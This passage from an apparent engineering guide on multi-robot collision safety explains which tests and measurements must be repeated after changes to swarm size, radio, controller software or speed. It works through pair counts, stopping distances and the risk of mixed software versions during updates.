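| 40 robots instead of 20 in the same area | Many-robot simulations and trials, radio measurements, collision rate from operation | Braking and low-speed contact trials |
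| New radio | Message delays and losses, radio-fault trials, the monitor's time budget, simulations that used the old delays | Braking and low-speed contact trials |
| New controller software | Simulations and physical encounters with the old controller, collision rate from operation | Braking and contact trials, and radio measurements if the messages are the same |
| Higher speed | Braking trials, encounters, the monitor's warning distance, collision rate from operation | Contact trials, if the 0.5 m/s limit on harmless contact stays the same |

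Doubling the swarm from 20 to 40 robots raises the number of pairs from 190 to 780. If encounters increase in proportion to pairs, there will be about four times as many encounters but only twice as many robot-hours. Harmful contacts per 1,000 robot-hours would therefore roughly double, even if each encounter stayed as safe as before.

A modest increase in speed can also greatly increase stopping distance and impact energy. Two robots approaching each other, each at 0.5 m/s, need a combined 22.5 cm to stop, with a 0.1 s delay and braking at 2 m/s². At 0.7 m/s, they need 38.5 cm, and the greatest possible impact energy nearly doubles.

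A changed setting counts as new software, as the geofence in Orlando illustrates. After a change, developers can rerun their stored simulation scenarios overnight, then repeat the forced encounters on real robots. They also need to plan the update itself, because robots running different versions may collide. If the old version uses ORCA, which splits each avoiding turn between two robots, and the new one gives one robot priority, an old robot may make only its half of the turn while a new robot with priority makes none. Testing each version in its own swarm would not reveal this, so the operator should update every robot before any moves, or test the mixed swarm as well.
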